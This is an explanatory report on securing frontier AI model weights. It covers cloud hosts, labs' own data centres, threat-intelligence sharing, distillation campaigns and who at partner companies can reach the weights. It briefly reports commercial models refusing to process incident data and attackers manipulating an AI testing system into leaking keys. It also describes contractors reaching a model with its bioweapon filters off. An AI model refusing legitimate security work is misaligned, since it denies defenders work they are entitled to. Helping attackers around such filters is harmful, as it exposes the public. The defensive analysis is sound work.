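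Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its monitoring system uses a language model to separate serious warnings from routine ones, and several warnings together pointed to a break-in. Engineers then used another model, the open-weight GLM-5.2, on their own machines to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which they said would usually take days. They had first tried commercial models, but those refused to process the attack data.

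Hugging Face detected the attack within days, while Microsoft took weeks to find Midnight Blizzard. But thousands of automated actions over a weekend are easier to spot than a patient spy reading a few mailboxes. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day, which suggests that its response that weekend was slower than it wanted.

A thief could steal a frontier model in two days from a host with fast, unrestricted connections. Copying 2 terabytes in that time requires about 12 megabytes a second, which is slow for a data centre. Under the limit of 100 kilobytes a second from the earlier example, the thief could copy only about 17 gigabytes, less than 1 percent of the file. A host that expects to find intruders within days rather than minutes therefore needs a similar limit on how fast the weights can be copied out.

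Hugging Face is an imperfect stand-in for a lab's host. Its business is sharing models that are mostly public, so it has less reason to restrict access to them than a company holding an unreleased model. It also isn't really an example of operating without big-tech clouds, because the stolen credentials included some for cloud services. The agents got in through a flaw in Hugging Face's own software for processing datasets, which running that software on a well-run cloud would not have removed.

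Nobody knows how often other labs' models have escaped in similar ways. KQED points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers to have disclosed such escapes, and that no law in force requires the others to disclose them.

### Smaller cloud companies

Outsiders have published much less about the security of smaller cloud companies than about Microsoft's. No government panel has spent months examining CoreWeave or Fluidstack. Their lack of a well-known breach is only weak evidence that they are secure, as it would be for a hyperscaler.

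Many of these companies have the usual security certificates, including SOC 2, for which an auditor checks controls that the company has described. A certificate can rule out some carelessness, but the Foundation for American Innovation found that the common standards were not designed for AI training. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, rates companies that rent out accelerators on criteria that include security, price, storage and reliability, so a company can do well overall without anyone having tested its defenses against spies.

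Isolation between customers depends partly on software that both smaller hosts and hyperscalers use. In July 2025, Wiz described a flaw in an Nvidia toolkit that many clouds use to run customers' programs on accelerators. A malicious program could have escaped its container, taken over the machine and accessed other customers' data on it. Nvidia released a fix, but each host or customer running the toolkit had to install it, so the speed of patching mattered more than who owned the data centre.

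A lab can avoid sharing hardware with other customers by renting whole machines, an arrangement known as bare metal because the host puts no virtualisation layer between the customer and the hardware. This also removes the layer where systems such as Amazon's Nitro enforce some of their protections. The host has to make sure that no earlier customer has altered the firmware, and the lab has to secure nearly everything that runs above it.

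Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report, according to rud.is, that model weights were becoming harder to protect, partly because new computing capacity was coming online at providers whose security was not equally mature. It didn't name the providers, so it could have meant a hyperscaler's newest site as well as a smaller company.

Newer hosts are a substantial part of the business. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029 from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also develops AI models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists Anthropic's commitments to the hyperscalers as at least $110 billion to Amazon, about $114.5 billion to Google and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, spread over seven to ten years. If Anthropic uses everything SpaceX has offered, SpaceX, which is new to cloud hosting, could be its largest supplier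 for several years.

SpaceX may protect those machines well, but outsiders have little basis for judging. Before sending weights to any host of this kind, a lab could ask how quickly the host installed the Nvidia fix, who checks the firmware, and whether an outside team has tried to steal a dummy model, since the answers would be better evidence of security than the host's size.

### Labs' own data centres

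Google and Meta train models in data centres they own, and SpaceX's AI business runs large sites around Memphis, Tennessee. OpenAI is developing the Stargate sites with partners including Oracle and SoftBank. Oracle supplies the computing at the first site, in Abilene, Texas, so OpenAI depends less on Microsoft there but still relies on an outside host.

Anthropic has taken a similar route. In November 2025, it announced a $50 billion plan with Fluidstack for data centres in Texas and New York. Its October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing described a wider programme called Anthropic Direct, under which the company began signing purchase commitments and leases around the end of September. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as essentially setting up its own data centres.

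Anthropic will lease capacity in the data centres rather than own them outright. Its partners will find the land, power and buildings and manage the sites once they open, so the partners' staff will be near the machines, much as a hyperscaler's would be. Anthropic gains more say over the design and more control of the software, but it must also do some of the security work that Amazon or Google would otherwise have done.

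The filing presents the move as a business decision. Anthropic's three main cloud suppliers compete with it, could put their own computing needs first, and may learn things about its business that help them. Anthropic also expects to save money in the long run. These may be good reasons to leave a hyperscaler, but they don't make the new sites more secure.

On 19 October 2026, a week before the filing became public, Anthropic updated its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety work it intends to do. It added goals for data-centre physical security and platform security because both "matter more as our own datacenter buildout and bare-metal deployments ramp up". Anthropic had previously relied on its cloud providers for the building and the hypervisor, and the new goals suggest that a lab leaving those providers has to replace the security they supplied.

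Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a longer list of security improvements by 1 July 2027, so it could meet that target while missing some of the new goals. If a Direct site starts running frontier models before then, the lab will depend on protections it has not finished building, unless the partner supplies them.

### Sabotage and air strikes

In early March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Kahn (2026) says drones or missiles struck all three. According to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026), Amazon said that drones "directly struck" the two sites in the Emirates, but that a nearby strike damaged the one in Bahrain.

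The attacks forced the sites offline and disrupted banking and payments, among other services. Amazon reported structural damage, power loss and, in some places, water damage from firefighting, and warned that recovery would take a long time. Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE* (2026) also reports that Amazon advised customers in Bahrain to move their work to other regions.

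These reports describe a loss of service, not a theft of model weights. Accelerators lose what is in their memory when an explosion cuts the power, and someone who recovers damaged disks poses little risk if the lab encrypts its stored checkpoints and keeps the key elsewhere. A lab with another copy in a safe place keeps its model and loses only computing time and perhaps the most recent part of a training run.

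The aftermath of a physical attack could create a risk of theft. Repair crews need access to damaged rooms, and a lab moving its models in a hurry may load them onto machines that nobody has properly checked. Backups in distant regions protect against bombs, but each extra copy gives spies another target. Encrypting the backups and holding the key separately is a reasonable compromise.

Data centers have limited protection against a missile strike. Fences, guards and door controls, like the sealed rooms in the draft SL5 standard, are designed to stop intruders and eavesdroppers, not missiles. Some small hosts rent out space in former military bunkers, but a site for training frontier models needs large cooling plants and power connections, which are hard to bury. An attacker can disable such a site by hitting that equipment, even if the servers are undamaged.

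Air defence is a job for governments, so a lab's main decision is where to build. A hyperscaler's customers can move to its other regions, although spare accelerators may be hard to find at short notice. A lab that puts most of its computing in one enormous site of its own has no comparable backup. RAND's list of threats also includes armed break-ins and military takeovers, which are more dangerous to the model weights than drones because soldiers could reach the machines intact.

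### What a lab could build alone

Even Anthropic, one of the richest labs, has not paid for its own data centres outright. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while the leases it had signed that had not yet started came to $321.4 billion, about 670 times as much (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Other companies own the buildings and chips, and they will want a say in how people use them.

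Forlini puts the rent for Anthropic Direct at $125.2 billion over the five-year lease, excluding interest, or about $25 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or $46.4 billion a year at that rate, so the rent would take more than half of its revenue. Fast revenue growth lightens the burden for Anthropic, but a smaller lab could not sign such leases. The rent pays for computing in general, and the extra cost of securing that computing to SL4 or beyond is not public. Nevo's estimate of tens of billions of dollars for full-scale SL5 sites assumed government help.

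A lab can fix its software and office security much sooner than it can change a building. OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026, according to one of NDTV's sources, and says it now reviews its internal tools regularly. It is less clear whether a lab will accept the delay this work causes. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". However, The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns.

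Cutting model weights off from the internet takes longer. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes of its main research systems under extreme security, partly to measure how much the security slowed people down. It also planned to run models in isolated environments in the near future. This progress was faster than its earlier doubts implied, and it suggests that a well-funded lab can do the software half of the job largely by itself.

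The prototypes lacked matching physical controls because Anthropic prioritized other work. Guards and escorts can start within months, but the shielded rooms and specially protected chips needed for SL5 take far longer. At a leased site, the lab also needs the building manager's agreement. It should get that agreement written into the lease, since a landlord has little reason to rebuild a finished data centre for a tenant who has already signed.

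## Threat intelligence shared between cloud companies and labs

A lab that moves from a hyperscaler to its own data centre has to replace the hyperscaler's guards and software, but it may still receive the hyperscaler's threat intelligence, which a company can share with outsiders.

Some threat intelligence is narrow, such as the address of a hacking group's server or the fingerprint of its malware, and a defender can block these at once. Broader knowledge of a group's habits, such as the kinds of staff it approaches and how it hides after a break-in, takes more work to use but stays useful for longer.

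### What a hyperscaler can see

A lab sees attacks on its own staff and systems, and the requests people send to its models. A hyperscaler can see parts of the same attack in several places. If a spy with a stolen password logs in to a lab from a rented server, the login may look normal to the lab. But a hyperscaler that saw the same server send phishing emails to a foreign ministry a month earlier would have good reason to warn the lab. Microsoft (2026) similarly argues that attack patterns can stay hidden when defenders analyse email, logins, devices and cloud activity separately.

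Microsoft (2025) says that each day it processes 100 trillion security signals, screens 5 billion emails and analyses 38 million possible signs of a compromised identity. These self-reported figures measure how much data the company collects, not how many threats it detects. For example, Microsoft learned of the Storm-0558 intrusion from a customer.

Google gets a similar range of evidence from Gmail, Android and its cloud. Amazon handles less email but rents out a huge number of servers, some of them to criminals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal who used ten Amazon servers to search 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys. But Amazon can't necessarily see what such a customer is doing. If Nitro keeps Amazon's staff from reading a lab's weights, it also keeps them from reading an attacker's files, so they have to rely on clues such as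 network traffic and payments.

Most of what these companies learn is about criminals. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) reports that at least 52 percent of attacks with a known motive were for money, and only 4 percent were purely for espionage. That 4 percent could still be many attacks, but a lab worried about states can't judge how much Microsoft knows about spies from the 100 trillion signals.

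### The 2024 action against state-linked accounts

In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had found five state-linked groups using OpenAI's models. Microsoft was tracking more than 300 hacking groups, including 160 that it linked to states. According to its *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), Microsoft observed the activity on servers and accounts it knew the five groups used, and then told OpenAI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* links two of the groups to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. OpenAI closed their accounts.

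Many of the requests were mundane. The Russian group, part of military intelligence, researched satellite communications and radar. The North Korean group looked up think tanks and drafted text that it could use in phishing emails. The Iranian group wrote an email meant to lure prominent feminists to a website it had built.

A question about radar looks harmless if it comes from a student. OpenAI could find the questions in its records but couldn't easily tell who was asking, and Microsoft could supply that information. The immediate benefit was modest because Microsoft had found no significant attacks that used the models and no new techniques, and the groups could open new accounts. Nothing Microsoft described suggests that any of them was trying to steal model weights.

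### Suspected copying through OpenAI's interface

A second warning concerned distillation, which doesn't require stealing a model's weights. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Improperly Obtained OpenAI Data* (2025) reports that in autumn 2024 Microsoft's researchers saw people they believed were linked to DeepSeek extracting a large amount of data through OpenAI's API, the interface that software developers pay to use. Microsoft told OpenAI, and both companies began investigating. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and Microsoft declined to comment, but OpenAI said it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models.

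Microsoft raised the alarm even though the API belonged to OpenAI, and Bloomberg does not say how Microsoft noticed the activity. It may have seen unusual traffic on the machines it rented to OpenAI, or it may have recognised the people from somewhere else. If it was the traffic, this is the best public example of a host giving a lab a warning that an outside company could not have given.

The problem continued after the warning. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI told US lawmakers that DeepSeek was using disguised methods to get around its defences. In September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of distilling American models. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies traced the campaigns to at least late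 2024. That fits the timing of Microsoft's discovery but doesn't independently confirm it, since the agencies may have relied partly on evidence from the same companies.

### What labs now find for themselves

By 2026, the leading labs had threat-intelligence teams of their own. Anthropic's September report covers operations that its team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance and distillation. OpenAI has published similar reports since 2024. One from June 2026, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, describes two groups of accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT for covert political campaigns.

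One of Anthropic's cases involved a Russian-speaking spy operation. Anthropic says its findings are consistent with public reporting that links the operation to Midnight Blizzard, the group that broke into Microsoft's corporate email. The operators targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. They stole a drone maker's software and copied the mailboxes of at least two companies that make drone parts.

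Anthropic could watch the spies build their tools with Claude, so a lab can know things about a state's hackers that a hyperscaler doesn't. Microsoft was better placed to see the tools in use. In July it published its own report on one of the spies' methods, which was to take over the guest Wi-Fi of some hotels and put malware on visitors' devices.

The spies also had AI agents test their malware against security products and rewrite it until it went undetected. This makes malware fingerprints, the easiest kind of intelligence to share, less useful, because an attacker may be able to replace all the listed files within hours. Knowledge of how a group behaves should stay useful for longer, and a hyperscaler's long records help build it.

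Another case involved Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, who targeted about 50 organisations. Their AI agents searched network equipment around the clock for unknown flaws, and one workflow found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Anthropic calls this espionage and says some of the material collected matched state intelligence priorities, but it does not say the Chinese government directed the work.

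The attackers who came closest to a lab's secrets were Russian-speaking criminals who wanted access to an unreleased Claude model. They manipulated an AI company's automated testing system into revealing its keys to several developers' models, then attacked about 30 more AI companies in four days. Anthropic says all their attempts to reach the unreleased model failed and that they never got into Anthropic's systems. If they had succeeded, they could have used the model but not copied its weights.

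### Distillation campaigns in 2026

Anthropic first described distillation campaigns against Claude in February 2026. The largest, by the Chinese developer MiniMax, involved more than 13 million exchanges (each a request and its answer), according to Just Security. The September report accuses seven Chinese developers and gives total counts for five of them. The daily averages below are those totals divided by the number of days, with May to July counted as 92 full days.

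| Developer | Period counted | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

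Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic had measured, although DeepSeek's ran at about half Alibaba's average rate during the two weeks Anthropic counted. Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning before answering by adding an instruction to each request, and used the results to train its Qwen models. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, but Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic detected the campaign, but Alibaba had obtained a great deal of data by the time it ended.

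Anthropic looks for distillation by examining account details and using classifiers, programs trained to recognise extraction attempts. It tries to link accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one at a time. This work depends mostly on records the lab already has, but other companies can help with attribution. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reports that industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms in some of the February cases.

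OpenAI's nearest equivalent is a smaller case it disclosed on 30 September. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says the operators tried to extract its models' hidden reasoning without breaking its encryption or getting into a database. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users, most of them apparently over two days in July. OpenAI stopped the activity by 28 July. These totals can't be compared directly with Anthropic's because OpenAI counted only requests that fitted a particular extraction pattern.

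Outsiders can check little of this. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) points out that OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence. Moonshot had denied in July that it built its Kimi K3 model by distillation, and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) notes that Beijing rejected the US agencies' accusations. Labs also have a commercial interest in portraying cheaper rivals' models as copies. But it would be surprising if both labs and three government agencies had invented the pattern.

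Anthropic says it shared intelligence from its cases with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", without specifying who received what. In the case of a network of fake dating apps, it says it told Apple and Google who had published the apps, and told other AI labs how the scammers had used their models. It also published some of the web addresses that attackers had used, so anyone can block them. OpenAI shared its distillation findings with government and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI labs.

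### Project Glasswing

Labs now help hyperscalers too. In April 2026, Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software, to 11 organisations, including Amazon's cloud business, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use to these partners and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted defenders to have the model first because it feared the model could make large-scale cyberattacks more likely.

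According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. The model also found several flaws in the Linux kernel that together let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. The Linux flaws are the most relevant to weight theft, because a thief with limited access to a server could have used them to reach everything else on it. The maintainers have fixed these flaws.

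The partners planned to search their own systems for weaknesses and run simulated attacks on them. This could protect model weights more than closing a spy's chatbot account would, since the same systems hold labs' models. Outsiders can't easily tell how much safer the three clouds have become. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on the fixes it could disclose, but cloud companies make some repairs without announcing them.

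Hyperscalers had a head start of about six months over most other hosts. On 6 October, Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into a wider programme in which qualifying security teams can apply to use its most capable models, including the newer Mythos 5.1. A smaller cloud company that qualifies could now look for flaws with much the same tools, though it would need enough engineers to fix what it finds.

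### Whether a lab has to be a customer

None of the published cases describes a hyperscaler warning a lab that someone was trying to steal its weights. Such warnings may well have gone unpublished, since neither side would have much reason to announce one. The public evidence is mainly about misuse and distillation, and is only indirectly useful for protecting weights.

The indirect value could still be considerable. The Russian operation that Anthropic described stole access to Microsoft 365 accounts by getting people to approve a login on a genuine sign-in page. The same trick would work on a lab's engineers, but a lab that hears about it early can warn its staff and block that kind of login. This lowers the lab's own risk (*a* in the earlier formula), wherever it keeps the weights.

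A lab can get this kind of warning from a company without renting its accelerators. In 2024, Microsoft promised that if it saw a known hacking group using any AI provider's models, it would notify the provider and share the relevant data. The promise is voluntary, but it applies wherever the provider hosts its models. A lab can also buy Microsoft's email and security products while keeping its weights elsewhere, and any lab can read government advisories.

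A cloud host can add what it sees on the machines that hold the model weights. It can notice an unusually large outbound transfer, or an administrator logging in from a server that a spy agency has used before. A lab or a smaller cloud company can also watch for large transfers, but recognising the server requires records of attacks on other organisations. A hyperscaler is more likely to have those records, though it could share a list of such servers with other hosts.

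Hosting models through a partner can also leave a lab's defences uneven. When OpenAI disclosed the July campaign, it still had to make sure that partner-hosted versions of its models had the same protections as its own service.

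## Who at the partner companies can reach the weights

A lab that hosts its models with partners has to know what each partner's people can do with them. News reports often say a cloud company "has access" to a model, but this can mean anything from a licence to build on the weights to an account for sending prompts.

### Four kinds of access

A legal right to the weights is permission in a contract to hold them, run them or build on them. A company with this right doesn't need to steal the weights, so the danger is that it guards its own copies poorly.

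Technical access means being able to log in to the machines, change the software that runs the model, or get the key service to release a key. A host's engineers may have this access even if their company has no right to keep the weights. Systems such as Amazon's Nitro are meant to deny ordinary administrators this access.

Technicians, guards and repair crews have physical access to the machines. Encryption and escorts limit what they can do, but the cheap attack on encrypted memory described earlier needed this kind of access.

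Finally, a customer may have permission only to send the model requests and read its answers. Such customers can misuse or distil the model, but they never receive the weights, and the lab can close their accounts.

These kinds of access don't always go together. For example, a company can have a licence to weights that its technicians can't read. Technicians can also work next to a server without the company having any right to copy what is stored on it.

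### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models

Microsoft has unusually broad intellectual-property rights to OpenAI's models and products. According to OpenAI (2025), an agreement announced that October extended these rights through 2032. They include models developed after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most work as well as people can.

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential development methods, which the agreement calls research, end in 2030, or earlier if an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has reached AGI. Weights, model architectures, and the code for running and fine-tuning models generally don't count as research. Microsoft keeps its rights to all of these, so its right to the weights of OpenAI's commercial models should last through 2032.

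Models that OpenAI builds only for research or internal use count as research. Fortune (2025) took this to mean that Microsoft would not get their weights. But Microsoft has rights to research until 2030 or AGI, so the announcement's wording seems to fit a shorter right better than no right. The difference matters because a lab's best model may be one it hasn't released. Only the full contract could settle which reading is correct.

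Microsoft may also use OpenAI's technology to try to build AGI itself. Until OpenAI declares AGI, models built this way are subject to limits on computing power, but the limits are well above what leading models needed in 2025.

OpenAI and Microsoft amended the agreement in April 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, so OpenAI can now license its models to other companies too. OpenAI can also sell all its products through any cloud company. The announcement doesn't mention the research rights, so it is unclear whether those changed.

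Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, discussed the licence with investors two days later (Microsoft, 2026). He said the company had a frontier model, "royalty free, with all the IP rights", and fully planned to exploit it. He gave two examples of products building on OpenAI's technology: a Copilot feature that searches a company's information in several steps, and a research tool that adjusts its reasoning to the complexity of the request. To build these, Microsoft's engineers may have needed to work on the models directly, but Nadella did not say who could open the weight files.

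The number of people at the partner companies who can reach the weights is not public. Microsoft had about 223,000 employees in June 2026, according to its annual report to investors, *Form 10-K* (2026). About 89,000 of them worked in operations, which includes data centres but also product support, consulting and manufacturing. Probably only a tiny fraction of employees can reach OpenAI's weights, but even one in a thousand would be 223 people, far more than the low tens that some of RAND's experts considered the maximum for a secure model.

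Microsoft's licence would let it hold and run OpenAI's models through 2032 even if OpenAI moved all its work to other clouds. OpenAI can therefore reduce its reliance on Microsoft's data centres much more easily than its reliance on Microsoft's security.

### OpenAI's other clouds

OpenAI had begun using other clouds before the April amendment. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, describes a summer 2025 deal to run OpenAI's services on Google's cloud. In February 2026, OpenAI announced plans to buy 2 gigawatts of computing capacity that uses Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. index.vn reports that OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business.

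Including Oracle, with its data centre in Texas, at least four outside companies supply OpenAI with computing or have agreed to. The published terms of the Amazon and Google deals don't include a licence like Microsoft's, which lets it lawfully hold a copy of the weights. But any host that runs OpenAI's models has technicians near the machines and engineers who maintain the software the models run on, and these people would be breaking the rules if they copied the weights.

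The new hosts add to Microsoft's access instead of replacing it. Under the October agreement, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, but OpenAI still had to sell its API through Azure. Since April, OpenAI has been free to run the same models on the clouds of Microsoft's direct competitors.

### Where Claude runs, and who operates it

Anthropic's hosting is harder to trace, because the company that sells a Claude model does not always run it. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* lists its main commercial models as available on Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex, Microsoft's Azure and Anthropic's own service, as well as the classified clouds described earlier.

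On Bedrock, Amazon operates the model. AWS's *Data protection* says that Amazon keeps a separate account for each model developer in every region (a group of data centres in one area) where it offers Bedrock. After the developer delivers a model, Amazon copies the software for running and training it into those accounts. The Bedrock team owns and operates the accounts, and the developer can't access them.

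This arrangement protects customers' prompts from the lab, but it also limits what the lab can check. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve its own staff's requests for weights, but it can't read Bedrock's logs to see whether anyone at Amazon has accessed the same weights there. It has to rely on Amazon's controls and on whatever reports the companies' contract requires.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says Bedrock uses a "zero operator access" model, with exceptions for some AI models. The claim is about customers' data, and a lab would be more reassured if Amazon said the same about the weights.

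Amazon also sells the Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* says that data sent to this service leaves the part of the system Amazon controls. Anthropic's later documentation says that for customer workspaces created before 18 September 2026, the model might run outside Amazon's cloud. AWS says its usual security certifications and audit reports don't cover the service. A lab that sells through a hyperscaler therefore can't assume the hyperscaler's security record applies to its model.

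Microsoft's version has changed since Anthropic's February list. In April 2026, a moderator on Microsoft Q&A (2026), the company's support forum, wrote that Anthropic ran Claude on its own infrastructure while Microsoft handled identity, billing and access to the API. Microsoft's machines may therefore not have held any weights at the time, even though the list included "Azure".

Customers can now run Claude on either Azure or Anthropic's infrastructure, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reports that the Azure option runs inference on Azure's machines, so the weights must be on them. But Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* says that Anthropic still operates the inference. Microsoft's staff maintain the hardware and the lowest software layers, while on Bedrock Amazon's staff also run the service above those layers.

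The table compares these arrangements. In every row, customers may use the model but don't receive its weights.

| Arrangement | Announced right to the weights | Who runs the model | Who can touch the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models in Microsoft's products | Broad licence through 2032 | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| OpenAI's own services on other clouds | None announced | OpenAI | The host |
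| Claude on Bedrock | Only to host and offer the model | Amazon | Amazon |
| Claude in Foundry, hosted on Azure | None announced beyond hosting | Anthropic | Microsoft |
| Claude in Foundry, hosted by Anthropic | None announced | Anthropic | Anthropic's own suppliers |

As the last row shows, "Anthropic infrastructure" is not separate from the clouds, because Anthropic's own service also depends on other companies' technicians. People disagree about whether those technicians count as insiders under Anthropic's security policy.

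Partners can also learn about a model without reaching its weights. In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that such deals can give the cloud company sensitive technical and business information that outsiders can't get. A lab can't take that information back by moving to another host. The report was about competition, and it doesn't show that any partner misused the information or let it be stolen.

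### How many places hold a copy

Published information gives only a wide range for how many places hold a popular Claude model. In February 2026, the minimum was probably two hosts, Amazon and Google, because Anthropic may have been running the Azure version itself and its own service could have used machines in those same two clouds. Hosting on Azure raises the minimum to three for the models offered there, which Anthropic describes as "some" of its Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models.

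The upper estimate for the number of copies depends on how many cloud regions hold the weights. Amazon has more than 30 regions, and each one with Bedrock has an account for Anthropic's models. If all of Amazon's regions held a copy, and Google and Microsoft had copies in ten more regions between them, there would be a little over 40 copies. A number in the tens seems plausible for a widely sold model, but the true figure could be well below 40.

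One reason is that a region where customers can order a model may not hold its weights. Amazon can accept a request in one region and run it in another, and it may keep an account for Anthropic in a region that lacks the newest model. Microsoft's options are even less specific about location. InfoQ (2026) reports that Foundry offers Claude only as "Global" or within a US data zone, and neither label identifies a data centre.

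Counting regions can also underestimate the number of copies. One region usually contains several data centres, and each may have many groups of accelerators with full copies of the weights. The lists also leave out training checkpoints, backups and models that only the lab's staff use. Anthropic describes some models as internal-only, but this refers to who may use them, and Anthropic may still run them on a host's machines.

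Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos 5 to invited users because of its hacking ability, while anyone can use Claude Fable 5. rud.is reports that the two models have identical weights and that Fable 5 runs with broader filters. Any host that serves Fable 5 would therefore also hold the weights of the restricted model.

The number of places where the weights are stored may grow for reasons unrelated to security. InfoQ quotes a consultant who wrote on Reddit that a large Dutch bank bars its staff from using Claude through Foundry because Microsoft offers no European data zone. If Anthropic and Microsoft add one, European customers will gain more control over where their data goes, but there will be another region from which the weights could be stolen.

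### A leaked file and a misused key

The risk that an outsider will leak a model depends heavily on the kind of access they have. In January 2024, for example, someone posted a language model called "miqu" on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that the model was his company's and said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked it.

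The customer had received a copy of the weights, so the employee could share them without breaking into Mistral. The files contained a compressed version of an older model that Mistral had trained from Meta's openly available Llama 2. This limited the damage, and so did Mistral's practice of giving away some of its other models. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a company identify its model and trace a leak.

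The data-labelling contractors who misused an Anthropic key in 2026 could have taken much less. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), they exploited a flaw in a platform for collecting human feedback on Claude. This let them reach the Mythos Preview model, running without the filters that block help with biological weapons, through a route that was open for several weeks.

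Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip. It could end the misuse just by closing the route, because the contractors had only been sending requests to models on machines they didn't control.

The incident also showed how little Anthropic knew about the people it relied on. About 50,000 people had used its models through the same feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic left the vetting to their employers, many of which couldn't screen out even the less sophisticated attackers. Anthropic conceded in a footnote to its August 2026 Risk Report that a hostile person could probably have got a job at one of these employers.

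Hyperscalers probably screen data-centre staff more carefully than a data-labelling company screens temporary workers. But a lab doesn't hire or supervise its host's employees either, and some of them have access that could expose the weights. A lab could reasonably ask its host who does the screening and what would disqualify an applicant.

Some companies still send weights to customers for good reasons. In July 2026, Microsoft announced a partnership that lets customers run Mistral's models in the public cloud, in systems the customers control, or on networks with no outside connection. The last option protects a government's or bank's data well, since nothing it types into the model has to leave the building. But the customer's staff then look after a machine holding the weights, and Mistral may not be able to tell if one of them copies the weights.

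### Are more hosts worth the extra copies?

Labs have good reasons to use several hosts, including resilience, even though each one adds to the risk of theft. When Iranian attacks shut Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, customers with capacity elsewhere could move their work. A lab with a single host could also lose its service through a software failure, a contract dispute or a government order.

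The other reason is bargaining power, since a host has less reason to accept a lab's security demands if it knows the lab can't leave. According to index.vn, OpenAI's chief revenue officer complained in an April 2026 memo that the partnership with Microsoft limited OpenAI's reach among business customers. The amendment that month removed the restriction on selling through other clouds. The memo was about sales, but a lab could use the same freedom to insist on escorts for technicians or access to a host's logs.

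Labs have less bargaining power over their cloud hosts when computing is scarce. Microsoft told investors in April that demand for Azure exceeded its capacity, so it could probably have found other buyers for most of the machines a departing lab gave up. A lab as large as OpenAI or Anthropic would still be hard to replace. But a lab that needs every accelerator it can get can't easily refuse a host over a security concern, and it may add more hosts simply because it is short of computing.

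A cloud company that has invested in a lab may have a stronger reason to protect the lab's weights. In October 2025, Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion, roughly 27 percent of the company. A theft that helped a rival copy OpenAI's products could reduce the value of that stake. That risk should make Microsoft's leaders more careful, but it does little to deter an employee who is working for a spy agency or is angry at the company.

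A lab can prepare for an outage by keeping an encrypted backup at a second company and loading the model there only if the first host fails, so the second company doesn't hold readable weights until then. Switching would take longer than with two live services, and the second company would need spare accelerators. For an internal research model, a delay of some hours or days is probably acceptable if it means fewer copies that a technician could attack. A public service would lose customers during the same delay, so its lab has more reason to keep two hosts running.

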